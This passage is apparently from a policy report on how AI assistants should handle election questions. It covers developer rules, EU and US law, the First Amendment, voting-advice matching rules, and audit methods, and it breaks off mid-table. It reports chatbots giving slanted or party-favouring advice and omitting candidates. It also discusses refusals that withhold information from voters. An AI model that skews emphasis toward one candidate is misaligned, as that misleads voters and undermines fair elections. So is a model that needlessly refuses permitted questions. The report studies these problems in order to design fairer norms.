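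Most laws on AI and elections deal with forged recordings, false voting information or machines that pose as people. An assistant that gave undecided voters only true information, but selected it to favour one candidate, would probably break none of these laws.

### OpenAI

After the 2024 US election, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked to ensure ChatGPT did not "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". It had also sent people with practical questions to CanIVote.org, a site backed by state election officials. About 1 million ChatGPT responses pointed there in the month before the vote.

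OpenAI's current policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October 2026), neither repeats nor withdraws the rule about recommendations. ChatGPT at first declined to name candidates in NPR's test before the midterms, so it may still be trained or instructed not to.

The 2026 statement makes a broader commitment that ChatGPT is to be objective by default and that its design should keep it from concealing "relevant facts or viewpoints" to nudge a user in one direction. ChatGPT shows data on registration, deadlines and polling places that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials, and it links to official sources. OpenAI also refuses political advertising, so a campaign cannot pay for a place beside an answer.

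The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". No other major developer has a public rule that so directly describes the slants a fact-checker would miss.

However, that rule is about agendas. If ChatGPT writes more about Tarrant because her campaign publishes more, it has no agenda, and the rule may not apply. Under a second principle, which fits this case better, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

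This principle works well for questions about vaccines or taxes but is hard to apply to candidates. There is no evidence for or against Peter Wicks in the way there is for or against a theory. If "acceptance" means support in the polls, the principle gives the front-runner more space.

OpenAI's models can lag well behind its Model Spec. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and the recommended answer gives the case for and then the case against. Sixteen months after OpenAI published that example, its model endorsed raising those taxes in The Washington Post's test of 30-word answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the company's current models.

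Users and developers can override the objectivity principle, but only with an explicit instruction, according to the same post. A user who mentions being a Democrat has not given one, so the answer's balance should stay the same. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products through system messages, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

That promise does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* partly closes this gap by barring anyone from using the company's services to run a public-facing campaign chatbot or to produce messages at scale for or against a candidate, even if the advocacy is only implied. A slanted voter guide from an outside developer might break this rule, but OpenAI would first have to decide it was campaign messaging.

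OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since February 2025, including on 18 August 2026. The summaries of these revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change specific to elections.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the principles to define five kinds of bias that the company can score. One is "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one perspective or leaving out others when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a single side. OpenAI accepts that an answer can be biased in this way "even when individual facts are correct". But its test excludes answers that use web search, which ChatGPT needs for many questions about current candidates.

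Another of the five is refusing a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts. ChatGPT therefore cannot meet the standard by avoiding politics, and a blanket refusal to recommend candidates, as in 2024, would need a justification. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Anthropic also counts refusals against its models. Bernard doubts that a refusal is in itself a sign of political bias. A refusal that applies equally to every candidate seems even-handed, though it may have other faults.

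### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (24 April 2026) states that the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly on Anthropic's tests. This is the most concrete public standard on emphasis, because anyone can compare the length of two passages.

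Anthropic's standard of equal depth also differs from OpenAI's standard of proportionate attention, because it would give a minor position as much care as a popular one. The two standards might produce much the same answer in a race between Tarrant and Wicks. With 61 candidates for governor, equal depth would require either a very long reply or one line for each. However, Anthropic's wording is about viewpoints, so it is unclear whether the company means it to apply to every candidate on a ballot.

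Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on its own website and app. When users ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or what is on the ballot, Claude shows a banner that links to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works. Claude relies on web search for news about candidates. In Anthropic's test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

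The April statement does not mention recommending candidates. In 2024, Anthropic banned the use of Claude to "promote a specific candidate, party or issue", but that rule applied to users, not to Claude's own advice. The fixes Anthropic listed after its election tests also included having Claude withhold personal "opinions" on controversial political topics.

The company has since become more permissive about campaigning. Its rules, as summarised in 2026, ban deceptive campaigns and misleading voting information but treat requests to write campaign content as legitimate. The company also defended the lists that Claude gave NPR, which suggests that it accepts matching candidates to a user's stated views, although it has not published a rule allowing this.

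### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In late 2023 Google promised a "responsible and cautious approach" to election topics, as quoted by Cen and colleagues. When Bernard checked in June 2026, Google still left AI text out of ordinary search results for election queries, but Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, answered them. On its elections page, Google promises direct links to official resources and does not discuss political bias.

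Bernard found no new statement from Microsoft for the 2026 elections. In 2023 the company mentioned partnerships to bring reliable election information to its search engine, Bing. Meta's 2026 statement covers covert influence campaigns and labels on AI-made advertisements, but not the answers of its assistant, Meta AI. The terms for Llama, Meta's downloadable model, prohibit the "creation or promotion of disinformation".

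xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear elections policy. Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok would readily endorse candidates. In NPR's later test it declined at first, as the other assistants did, so the lack of a published rule does not show how a product will behave. Some of these companies may also have published more after June, since several important statements in 2024 came later in the year.

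| Developer | Recommending a candidate | Voting information | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ruled out in 2024; the 2026 statement does not mention it | Democracy Works data and official links in ChatGPT | No selective emphasis or omission; attention in proportion |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned in the 2026 statement | Banner leading to TurboVote | Equal depth for different viewpoints |
| Google | No rule in its elections statement | Links to official resources | Not mentioned in its elections statement |
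| Microsoft | No 2026 statement found | Partnerships for Bing, announced in 2023 | No 2026 statement found |
| Meta | Nothing about Meta AI | Nothing about Meta AI | Nothing about Meta AI |
| xAI | No clear policy | No clear policy | No clear policy |

### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for a list of "high-risk" uses. One entry covers systems intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum or the voting behaviour" of people. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics.

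A general assistant probably falls outside this entry. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer their assistants for a wide range of uses that does not include swaying votes. The number of voters who ask for advice does not change that purpose. A company that advertised its assistant as a way to decide how to vote would find it harder to argue that the assistant falls outside the entry.

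The Act can apply to a specialised product built on a general model. A developer who turns an assistant into a system for influencing votes takes on the provider's duties. A voting advice chatbot is a harder case, because its makers could argue that they intend only to inform voters.

The duties include managing risks, checking training data for certain biases, keeping records and allowing human oversight. None sets a standard for how much space each candidate should get. Under the Act, the duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

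Other parts of the Act apply to general assistants but don't cover slanted answers well. Since February 2025 the Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban might cover deliberately hiding facts from millions of voters, but it would not cover an imbalance that comes from the pages a search happened to find, because nobody chose it as a technique. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, but knowing this doesn't show them what an answer left out.

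The makers of the most capable models also have a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. It lists "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, among the risks they should assess. A company could assess this risk thoroughly without deciding how its models should describe a mayoral race. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

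The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to elections. In guidelines published in April 2024, the European Commission advised these services to base AI-generated election information on reliable sources as far as possible, warn users about errors, and direct them to official information. It also advised platforms to consider media pluralism when they design the systems that recommend content.

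This guidance is not itself binding, but a company that ignores it may have to show that its own measures work as well. It covers AI features inside services the Commission has formally designated, such as Google Search and Bing, but does not cover all chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. However, these duties apply only after a service is designated, and the Commission was still assessing ChatGPT in late 2025.

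The Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information, including by determining its "relative order or prominence". Platforms that use such systems must explain the main criteria behind them. This duty was written for feeds and lists of other people's content, and it probably does not cover a single answer composed by an AI. Even if it did, a company that explained its ordering could still put the same candidate first every time.

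### The Dutch regulator

The Dutch data protection authority has gone further than most regulators in criticising chatbots' voting advice, but it did so through a public warning, which advises voters what to avoid without ordering companies to change their products. De León and colleagues report that, after the authority's October 2025 test, its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids and that steering voters towards unsuitable parties threatens free and fair elections.

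The authority's strongest powers come from EU data protection law, which gives special protection to information about a person's political opinions. A voter who types her views on immigration into an assistant is sharing such information, so the authority can investigate what the company does with it. The authority can also act on false statements about an identifiable candidate. Data protection law is much harder to use against an assistant that handles the voter's data properly but recommends the same two parties to nearly everyone.

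The authority also coordinates the oversight of algorithms in the Netherlands, which helps explain why it tested voting advice. Coordinating other regulators does not by itself give it the power to decide how often a chatbot should name each party.

### Federal purchasing and state laws in the United States

The clearest American rule on political neutrality is a July 2025 executive order, aimed at what the administration calls "woke" AI, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's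 principles into their contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

The order does not regulate what a voter sees in the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude app. It may still influence those products, because maintaining separate models for the government and everyone else is expensive. The order concerns intentional bias, so it would not cover an assistant that favoured a party by accident.

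More than half of US states have election laws that mention AI, and nearly all of these laws target deepfakes, which are realistic forged images or recordings. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Other states require a label on deepfakes. None of these deepfake rules covers a text answer that leaves out the library closures, because the answer contains no forged image or recording.

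A California law in force since 2019 covers text as well. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. ChatGPT and Claude comply simply by being open about being AI.

Proposals in Congress have the same focus. OpenAI supports a bill against materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates and another that would require guidance for election offices. As Bernard reads them, neither bill seems to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content. Senator Mark Warner's letter to technology companies in March 2026 also focused on deceptive media.

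### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution would make a law requiring chatbots to give balanced answers very hard to defend. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media, the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Broadcasting is the main exception. The Court upheld a fairness rule for broadcasters in 1969 because frequencies were scarce, and that reason does not apply to chatbots.

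A ban on recommendations would face a similar First Amendment problem. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court sided with an editor whom the state had charged with a crime for publishing an election-day editorial that urged people to vote a certain way. If an assistant's answer has the same protection as an editorial, a state could not forbid the assistant to recommend a candidate.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI answers. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that content decisions made by an AI might receive less protection than those made by people. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of a case about the company Character.AI, was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Developers can respond by pointing to documents like the Model Spec as evidence that they choose how their models discuss politics.

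States have more freedom to act against false information about how to vote. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that they may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. But federal appeals courts have struck down laws against falsehoods about candidates in Minnesota and Ohio. Deepfake laws are vulnerable too. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one of them on First Amendment grounds. A state that struggles to ban a forged video of a candidate is very unlikely to be able to regulate which true facts an assistant mentions.

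The government has more freedom to set requirements as a customer, because it can specify what it wants to buy. Companies can also voluntarily make binding commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so in principle it could act against a company that advertised a neutral assistant while knowing it was slanted. Such a case would depend on what the company had promised, and the meaning of words like "objective" is easy to dispute.

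### Applying the rules to the mayoral race

The four slanted answers about Tarrant and Wicks show the limits of the companies' rules. The answer with three extra sentences about Tarrant's bus plan is the easiest to fault. It fails Anthropic's test of equal depth, and OpenAI would have to explain why the plan deserved more attention than Wicks's road repairs.

The answer that omits the library closures should also fail under OpenAI's rules, which treat concealing relevant facts as a form of steering. But someone has to decide that the closures are relevant, and the rule on steering would also require an agenda. Anthropic's standard is less helpful here, because without the sentence about the closures the answer has two sentences about Tarrant and three about Wicks, so a simple comparison of length would suggest that it favours Wicks.

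Under the Model Spec, the assistant should avoid subjective terms on controversial topics. Changing "golf course" to "public green space" would probably be allowed, because a reviewer could reasonably regard the new term as a plain description.

The reordered answer keeps all six sentences but puts Tarrant's strengths first and her library vote last. It breaks no rule that OpenAI or Anthropic has published. California requires officials to rotate the order of candidates' names on statewide ballots, but neither company has published an equivalent rule for the order of names in an answer.

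## Which norms for election questions can be defended

Before a developer can set rules about order, emphasis and omission, it has to decide whether its assistant should discuss candidates at all. It can choose among five broad norms. The table shows what each would mean for a resident who asks whether to vote for Tarrant or Wicks.

| Norm | What the resident gets |
|---|---|
| Decline and refer elsewhere | A link to the local newspaper's election page |
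| Give only procedural facts | The date, the polling hours and the names of both candidates |
| Describe all candidates even-handedly | The six facts about Tarrant and Wicks, with no conclusion |
| Match priorities to positions by a disclosed method | Questions about buses, roads and libraries, then a score for each candidate and the calculation behind it |
| Recommend when asked | "Vote for Tarrant", with reasons |

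No single norm suits every question, but a developer can combine several. The most defensible combination gives everyone accurate procedural facts and describes the candidates even-handedly by default. If voters state their priorities, the assistant can use a published method to match those priorities to candidates. Refusing to discuss candidates withholds too much information from voters, and a recommendation based on the model's own priorities gives one company too much influence.

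### Refusing, or giving only procedural facts

The case for refusing to discuss candidates is that a popular assistant can pass the same slight lean to everyone who asks, whereas a columnist with a bad argument misleads only one newspaper's readers. Refusal avoids this and treats all candidates alike.

German courts accept similar reasoning about public buildings. *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung* (Bäcker, 2020), a review of court decisions on political parties, describes a ruling that public bodies have no general duty to lend parties their halls. They may restrict the use of a hall as long as the restriction is general and treats every party equally.

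However, even when an assistant treats candidates equally by refusing to answer, it can put less informed voters at a disadvantage. A resident who knows nothing about either candidate may have to guess, while one who reads the local paper loses little. Atkinson and Saproza estimated that Gemini's advice would most help people with little interest in politics or little formal education. They also argue that assistants can reach these people more easily than voting advice applications can, because the users of those applications tend to be young, well educated and already interested in politics.

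This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it is indirect. The German gains are calculations, and no respondent saw or acted on the advice. In the Caucus AI poll, voters without a party preference were less likely than partisans to expect to use a chatbot. Refusing to answer can hurt the least informed voters only if they ask a chatbot, although those who do ask probably have fewer other sources.

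A good referral partly makes up for a refusal. A link to a page comparing Tarrant and Wicks would help the resident, but many local races have no such page. Refusals also have to be consistent. In NPR's test before the midterms, most of the assistants stopped refusing after a few prompts, so persistent users still get an answer, along with any slant in it.

Procedural facts are easier to defend because officials can confirm them, and a voter who misses a deadline may lose the chance to vote. They still require some judgement, since even a list of candidates has to put someone first. It is hard to oppose a norm that assistants provide at least these facts, but providing nothing more has the same drawback as refusal, because polling hours do not help anyone choose a mayor.

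### Describing candidates even-handedly

An even-handed description informs voters and leaves the choice to them. In the experiments with balanced chatbots, people learned about the parties, but average support for them barely changed.

Even-handedness risks making a false claim look like one side of a debate, a problem journalists call false balance. Suppose Wicks claims that closing the libraries cost the town money, but the audited accounts show that it saved money. An answer that gave one sentence to Wicks's claim and one to Tarrant's denial would leave the resident thinking that nobody knows whether the closures saved money.

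An assistant can avoid false balance by being even-handed about values but not about facts that a reliable record settles. Whether the town should spend more on buses or on roads depends on what residents want, so the assistant should present both plans fairly. But if the accounts show whether the closures saved money, the assistant should report the result, whichever candidate benefits.

An AI has to hold both candidates to the same standard of evidence, even if it then corrects one more often than the other. If Wicks had made four false claims and Tarrant one, correcting one claim from each would hide that difference.

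People will still disagree about what is settled. For instance, the accounts may leave out what residents now spend travelling to another library. The assistant should therefore name the record it relies on and claim no more than that record shows. If it checked only Wicks's claims, its answer could be accurate but still slanted, so a workable rule is to check every factual claim the answer repeats, whoever made it.

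### Matching by a published rule

Voting advice applications have matched voters with parties for more than twenty years. The best-known one in Germany is the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). People used it 15.7 million times before the 2017 federal election, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*.

Users agree with, disagree with or stay neutral on 38 statements that the parties have also answered. Under the scoring in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a party gets two points for giving the same answer as the user, one point if only one of them is neutral, and none if their answers are opposite. Statements the user marks as important count double, and skipped statements do not count.

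In the agency's worked example, the user skips two statements and marks seven of the others as important. The maximum is therefore 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86 points. The best match scores 54 points, or 62.8%, and the next scores 49, or 57.0%. Anyone can repeat this calculation, and since 2021 users have also been able to change their answers and weightings to see the effect on the result.

Publishing a rule does not make it neutral, because two reasonable rules can give opposite advice. In the earlier example, the weighted distance rule ranked a party close to the voter on immigration, her top priority, above one that agreed with her exactly on taxes and climate, which she rated 2 and 3 for importance. A rule that counted only exact agreement, with the same importance ratings, would give the first party no points and the second party five.

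Such reversals are common with real voters. *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) used people's answers to StemWijzer, a popular Dutch application, and found that a majority would have received different advice if the match had been calculated another way.

Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, simulated 500,000 sets of 36 statements with a sample of Belgian voters and found that the choice of statements had a considerable effect on the voting advice. *Measuring Congruence Between Voters and Parties in Online Surveys* reports that even small changes in wording sometimes alter how closely a voter seems to agree with a party.

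*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these design choices using data from Smartvote, Switzerland's main voting advice application. It estimates how much more often each choice could make a party or candidate appear among the top recommendations.

| Design choice | Largest relative increase |
|---|---|
| Which questions to include | 261% |
| How to break ties | 210% |
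| How to calculate the match | 105% |
| How much weight to give important questions | about 15% |
| The order of the questions | 6% |

These are best cases for someone trying to manipulate the results, and relative increases can look large for a small party, since an increase of 105% could mean going from 2% of recommendations to about 4%. The order of the questions mattered far less than which questions the designers asked and how they calculated the match.

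Candidates can exploit a published rule as well. Smartvote uses straight-line distance. For two equally weighted questions, the distance is

*d* = √((*v*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*v*₂ − *c*₂)²)

where *v* is the voter's answer and *c* the candidate's, from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Suppose a voter answers 100 to one question and 0 to the other. A candidate who answers 100 to both is √(0² + 100²) = 100 away. One who answers "rather yes", or 75, to both is √(25² + 75²) ≈ 79 away and looks like the better match, although both candidates take the same side on each question. If the rule simply added the two gaps, they would tie. Berdoz and colleagues found that consistently moderate answers could make a party or candidate appear up to 248% more often.

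Publication does let people find and dispute these problems. Atkinson and Saproza point out that it is much harder to see how a language model matches voters with parties. They also cite research in which models placed German parties poorly, judged against the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers.

One advantage of assistants is that voters can raise any issue instead of answering a fixed list of questions. A developer could keep this advantage by using the model only to turn the voter's words into a list of positions and priorities. The voter would correct the list, and an ordinary program would then compare it with sourced candidate positions to calculate the match.

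Candidates in a small town may not have sourced positions on every issue. Tarrant supports the parking charges and voted for the library closures, and Wicks supports selling the golf course, but neither has a known view on the other's plan, and Wicks has no known view on the libraries. If the program followed the Wahl-O-Mat's rule and treated missing positions as neutral, a resident who opposed all three measures would score two points with Wicks and one with Tarrant, only because Wicks has taken fewer positions. The program should score only issues on which both candidates have a known position, and give no score if there are none.

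Matching on issues also leaves out character and competence, so it would ignore Wicks's tax fine. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* argues that current applications do not achieve their stated aim of making voters more competent. Matching therefore works better alongside a description of the candidates than in place of one.

### Recommending when asked

Adults are free to ask a friend how to vote and to ignore the answer. A voter with ten minutes before the polls close may reasonably prefer an imperfect recommendation to a long comparison, and withholding the recommendation can seem patronising.

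But friends have different views and make different mistakes, while an assistant may make the same mistake with thousands of people. A resident also knows roughly what her friends care about. If she gives an assistant no priorities, the model has to supply them, and she cannot easily find out what they were. Even when given voters' views, chatbots heavily favoured some parties in the German and Dutch audits.

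A conditional answer avoids much of this problem. An example is "If more buses matter most to you, Tarrant is the candidate with a plan to pay for them." This answer relies on a priority and a fact, and the resident can reject either. When someone asks for a recommendation, the assistant can ask what matters most to them and answer in this form. If they don't want to say, it can give one such sentence for each candidate. The assistant still has to choose which priorities to mention, but the resident can see which ones it chose.

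### Rules for order

A developer could choose the first candidate at random, follow the ballot, or follow the user's question.

Random order is the fairest of these across many users. In 1,000 conversations, Tarrant would come first about 500 times, usually between 484 and 516. An ordinary random-number generator should choose the order, because a language model told to pick at random may still favour one name. The drawback is that each resident reads only one answer, and someone who sees Tarrant first gains nothing from a neighbour seeing Wicks first.

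Listing candidates in ballot order is easy to check and helps voters find the names again in the polling booth. It also repeats any advantage the ballot order gives a candidate. If officials draw a single order for the whole town, every resident will see the same name first in the AI's answer and again on the ballot.

Following the user's question is natural when it concerns one candidate. A resident who asks about Wicks's road plan should not have to read about Tarrant first. When the question names both, this rule may favour the better-known candidate, whom people are perhaps more likely to mention first. The rule gives no guidance when the question names neither.

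Alternating which candidate comes first from issue to issue could do more for the individual reader. The balanced answer about Tarrant and Wicks already does this. It starts with Tarrant on experience, Wicks on criticisms, and Tarrant again on plans. Tarrant's sentences are therefore first, fourth and fifth, and Wicks's are second, third and sixth, so their positions add up to nearly the same total, 10 for Tarrant and 11 for Wicks.

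With four topics, the order Tarrant, Wicks, Wicks, Tarrant, Wicks, Tarrant, Tarrant, Wicks gives each candidate position numbers that add up to 18. Any order still puts someone first and someone last, so alternating the candidates balances their average position without removing any special advantage of being first or last.

Alternating search results cancelled out the net shift in votes in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, but alternation remains untested in short prose answers. It has few drawbacks, however, and makes the candidates easier to compare. For a general question about two candidates, the best rule is to alternate between them by issue and choose at random who comes first, though long lists of candidates need a simpler rule.

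Ties need a rule too. According to Berdoz and colleagues, Smartvote breaks them by surname, which always favours the same people. A random draw would be fairer, and an assistant could also tell the user that the candidates tied.

### Rules for emphasis

Giving each candidate a section of equal length is simple to check and protects challengers, who usually have a shorter public record. But it can force an assistant to pad one section or cut something important from the other. For example, Tarrant has eight years of council votes and Wicks has none, so an assistant might have to pad Wicks's section or leave out important votes from Tarrant's.

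Giving each candidate space in proportion to their record would tell the resident more about how Tarrant has governed. It would also give incumbents more space in almost every race and reward campaigns that publish a lot. More space doesn't always help a candidate, since a long record contains more to criticise, but a challenger who gets one line may not seem serious.

A better rule is for the assistant to answer the same questions about each candidate and let the length vary with the answers. The questions might cover experience, main plans and the most important well-documented criticism. If the assistant finds nothing for one of the questions, it should tell the user.

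Under this rule, ChatGPT's uneven answer to Adam Johnson about the West Virginia Senate race would be acceptable if ChatGPT had searched equally hard for information on both candidates. Applying the rule would also reveal a slant that counting words would not, such as listing two strengths for Tarrant but one strength and one criticism for Wicks.

The choice of questions still matters, because Wicks has nothing to put forward if asked "What has the candidate achieved in office?" but can mention his firm if asked "What experience does the candidate bring?"

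### Which candidates must appear

Leaving out a candidate is the hardest omission to justify. In 2019, a German court considered a closely related question in a dispute over the Wahl-O-Mat.

The first version, in 2002, covered only parties that were in parliament or polled above 3%. Since 2009, every party with an approved list has been able to take part. All 41 parties answered the statements for the May 2019 European election, according to bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019). But users had to select up to eight parties before they could see how well any of them matched.

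The small party Volt Deutschland went to court. On 20 May, six days before the election, the Cologne Administrative Court ruled in urgent proceedings that the agency could not make users choose a limited number of parties to compare. The limit put small and little-known parties at a disadvantage, which violated their constitutional right to equal opportunity. Bäcker, who quotes the order at length, notes that the same court had accepted the eight-party limit in 2011 and expressly changed its view.

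Users could go back and select eight other parties, but the court held that this did not solve the problem, because they had to choose before seeing the scores. A party that agreed with a user on nearly everything could be missing from the results because the user had never heard of it. The court also thought the limit defeated the tool's purpose of getting people to engage with the parties' programmes.

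The tool already included small parties, and the court objected only to the limit on comparing them. News coverage made this unclear. DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reported that the tool "offered advice about up to eight political parties" and quoted an agency spokesman on revising it "to include smaller parties".

The agency switched the tool off, and the urgent proceedings ended in a settlement. The agency had told the court that it could not make the change in time for technical reasons, but the court did not find this credible. A month later, bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, explained that "technical" referred to the tool's educational concept, not to programming. The agency had designed the steps to inform people, not to tell them how to vote. By that summer, users could compare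 themselves with all the parties at once.

The ruling applied a duty of public bodies, so it does not bind a private AI company, but its reasoning is still useful. An assistant that quietly reduces a race to the "main" candidates is worse than the old Wahl-O-Mat, because the user does not choose which candidates to leave out. In the Dutch audit, chatbots left out several parties this way. An assistant should compare all the candidates first and shorten the list afterwards.

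Limited space can sometimes justify leaving a party out. In February 2025, the Cologne court ruled that a public broadcaster did not have to invite the leading candidate of the BSW, a small party, to an election debate programme. On the same day, a court in Baden-Württemberg ruled differently in a case about the same party (Etteldorf, 2025, *Administrative courts rule on access to public broadcasters' election debates*). Limited space is a weaker reason to leave a candidate out of a written answer than out of a televised debate, because naming another candidate takes only two or three words.

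The safest rule is to name everyone on the official ballot when a user asks who is running or wants a general comparison. If the assistant describes only some of them in detail, it should tell the user how it chose them. A polling threshold is a weak criterion because low visibility can keep a candidate's support low.

### Three hard cases

**A candidate who denies the last result.** Suppose Wicks also stood for mayor four years ago and lost by 212 votes. A recount confirmed the result and a judge rejected his complaint, but he still claims that he won. An even-handed assistant could write, "Wicks says he won the last election, but the official count and a recount showed that he lost by 212 votes." It should not write only that the result is disputed.

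This belongs in a general comparison because it bears on how Wicks would treat an election as mayor. The assistant should still leave room for his road plan, and it need not search for a false claim by Tarrant to match his. If she had denied a similar result, the assistant should describe her in the same words. If Wicks only wanted stricter rules for postal voting, that would be a policy proposal, and the assistant should present the arguments for and against it.

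In a race with twelve candidates, a full comparison at 150 words each would run to 1,800 words, and many people would stop before the end. The assistant could instead use about 180 words, giving each candidate one 15-word line on the same point, such as their main plan, in random or ballot order. It could then ask which issues matter to the user.

The assistant could then describe the closest three or four candidates in more detail, while still showing its method and the remaining names. If the fourth and fifth candidates scored almost the same, it should tell the user or include both. If it found no plan for a candidate, it should say so rather than drop the name.

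If a user asks for one sentence on the mayoral race, the assistant could write, "Tarrant would raise parking charges to pay for more buses, while Wicks would sell the town's golf course to pay for road repairs." At 23 words, this is under the 30-word limit The Washington Post set in its test of political answers.

The sentence gives each candidate one plan, with its cost, and leaves out the criticisms of both. It is fair to the candidates but may not tell a resident who cares most about the libraries what they need to know. One sentence cannot hold everything relevant, so the assistant should offer more detail, for example through a link. With twelve candidates, a single sentence can do little more than name them.

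### If no presentation is neutral

A more general objection is that no neutral presentation exists. Every answer has to put something first, choose particular words and leave out most of what is true. Even the balanced answer about Tarrant and Wicks depends on someone's decision that those six facts matter most. People who think a mayor's main job is policing could reasonably object that the answer does not mention crime.

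Some presentations are less slanted than others, even though none is completely neutral. An answer has to name one candidate first, but choosing the order by coin toss is fairer than always starting with Tarrant. The Wahl-O-Mat likewise became fairer when it stopped making users choose eight parties in advance, although no set of 38 statements is neutral.

People who disagree about what a neutral answer would contain can still agree on how an assistant should produce one, much as Hewitt and colleagues argue for deliberative polls. For election answers, a developer can meet at least these requirements:

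- The assistant treats candidates the same way when only their names or parties change.
- The developer can justify each rule without referring to who benefits from it.
- Factual claims meet the same standard of evidence for every candidate.
- Users can see how the assistant selected its material, what it could not find, and how to ask for more.

A rule can meet these standards and still produce an unfair result. For example, a rule that an answer must always begin with experience in elected office passes the name-swap test, because it would put Wicks first if he had Tarrant's record. But it would favour incumbents in nearly every race. Developers also need to look at who tends to gain from a rule over many elections. They can reduce the temptation to favour particular people by setting their rules before they know who the candidates are. They could also ask reviewers from several parties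 to check whether the rules tend to favour certain kinds of candidate, although independents would have no party to represent them.

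## How compliance could be checked

An outsider can check the simplest rules by asking an assistant about elections a thousand times or more and counting, for example, how often it names each candidate first when the rule is to choose the first at random. Slants that only some users see are much harder to find, because detecting them requires answers from real users or access to the company's records.

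### From rules to measurements

| Rule | What to measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first candidate at random | The share of answers that name each candidate first | Everything after the first name |
| Answer the same questions about each candidate | Words, favourable facts and unfavourable facts per candidate | Whether the questions suit one candidate better |
| Leave out nothing important | The share of facts on an agreed list that the answers include | Facts that nobody put on the list |
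| Treat candidates alike when only their names change | Differences between answers before and after a swap | Slant that comes from the sources |

A short program is enough to compute the first measure. In a two-candidate race the benchmark is 50%, as long as the questions name neither candidate or name each one first half the time. Auditors who pool many races should also record which candidate is the incumbent, because each party could come first half the time even if incumbents nearly always came first.

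It is more useful to count facts by whom they help than to count words, since the sentence about Wicks's tax fine helps Tarrant.

Name-swap tests are awkward with real candidates, because the model already has information about them and a web search will find more. Auditors can instead give the assistant a file of invented facts about Tarrant and Wicks, ask for a comparison, and then repeat the request with the names exchanged. If the assistant describes eight years on the council as "long experience" under one name and "a career politician" under the other, repeating the test will show whether the name or chance caused the difference. But supplying the facts bypasses the web search, where many imbalances probably begin.

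### A score that takes position into account

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, developed a score for Twitter's search results that can be adapted to prose. Each item gets a number *s* for its political leaning. The average leaning of the first *r* items is

*B*(*r*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sᵣ*) / *r*

The *output bias* of a list of *n* items is the average of *B*(1) through *B*(*n*). The *input bias* is the ordinary average of all the items, ignoring their order. Subtracting the input bias from the output bias leaves the *ranking bias*, the part that comes from the order.

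A sentence in an election answer can score +1 if it helps Tarrant and −1 if it helps Wicks. The answer below has the six familiar facts and four new ones.

| Position | Sentence | Score | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarrant has sat on the town council for eight years. | +1 | 1.00 |
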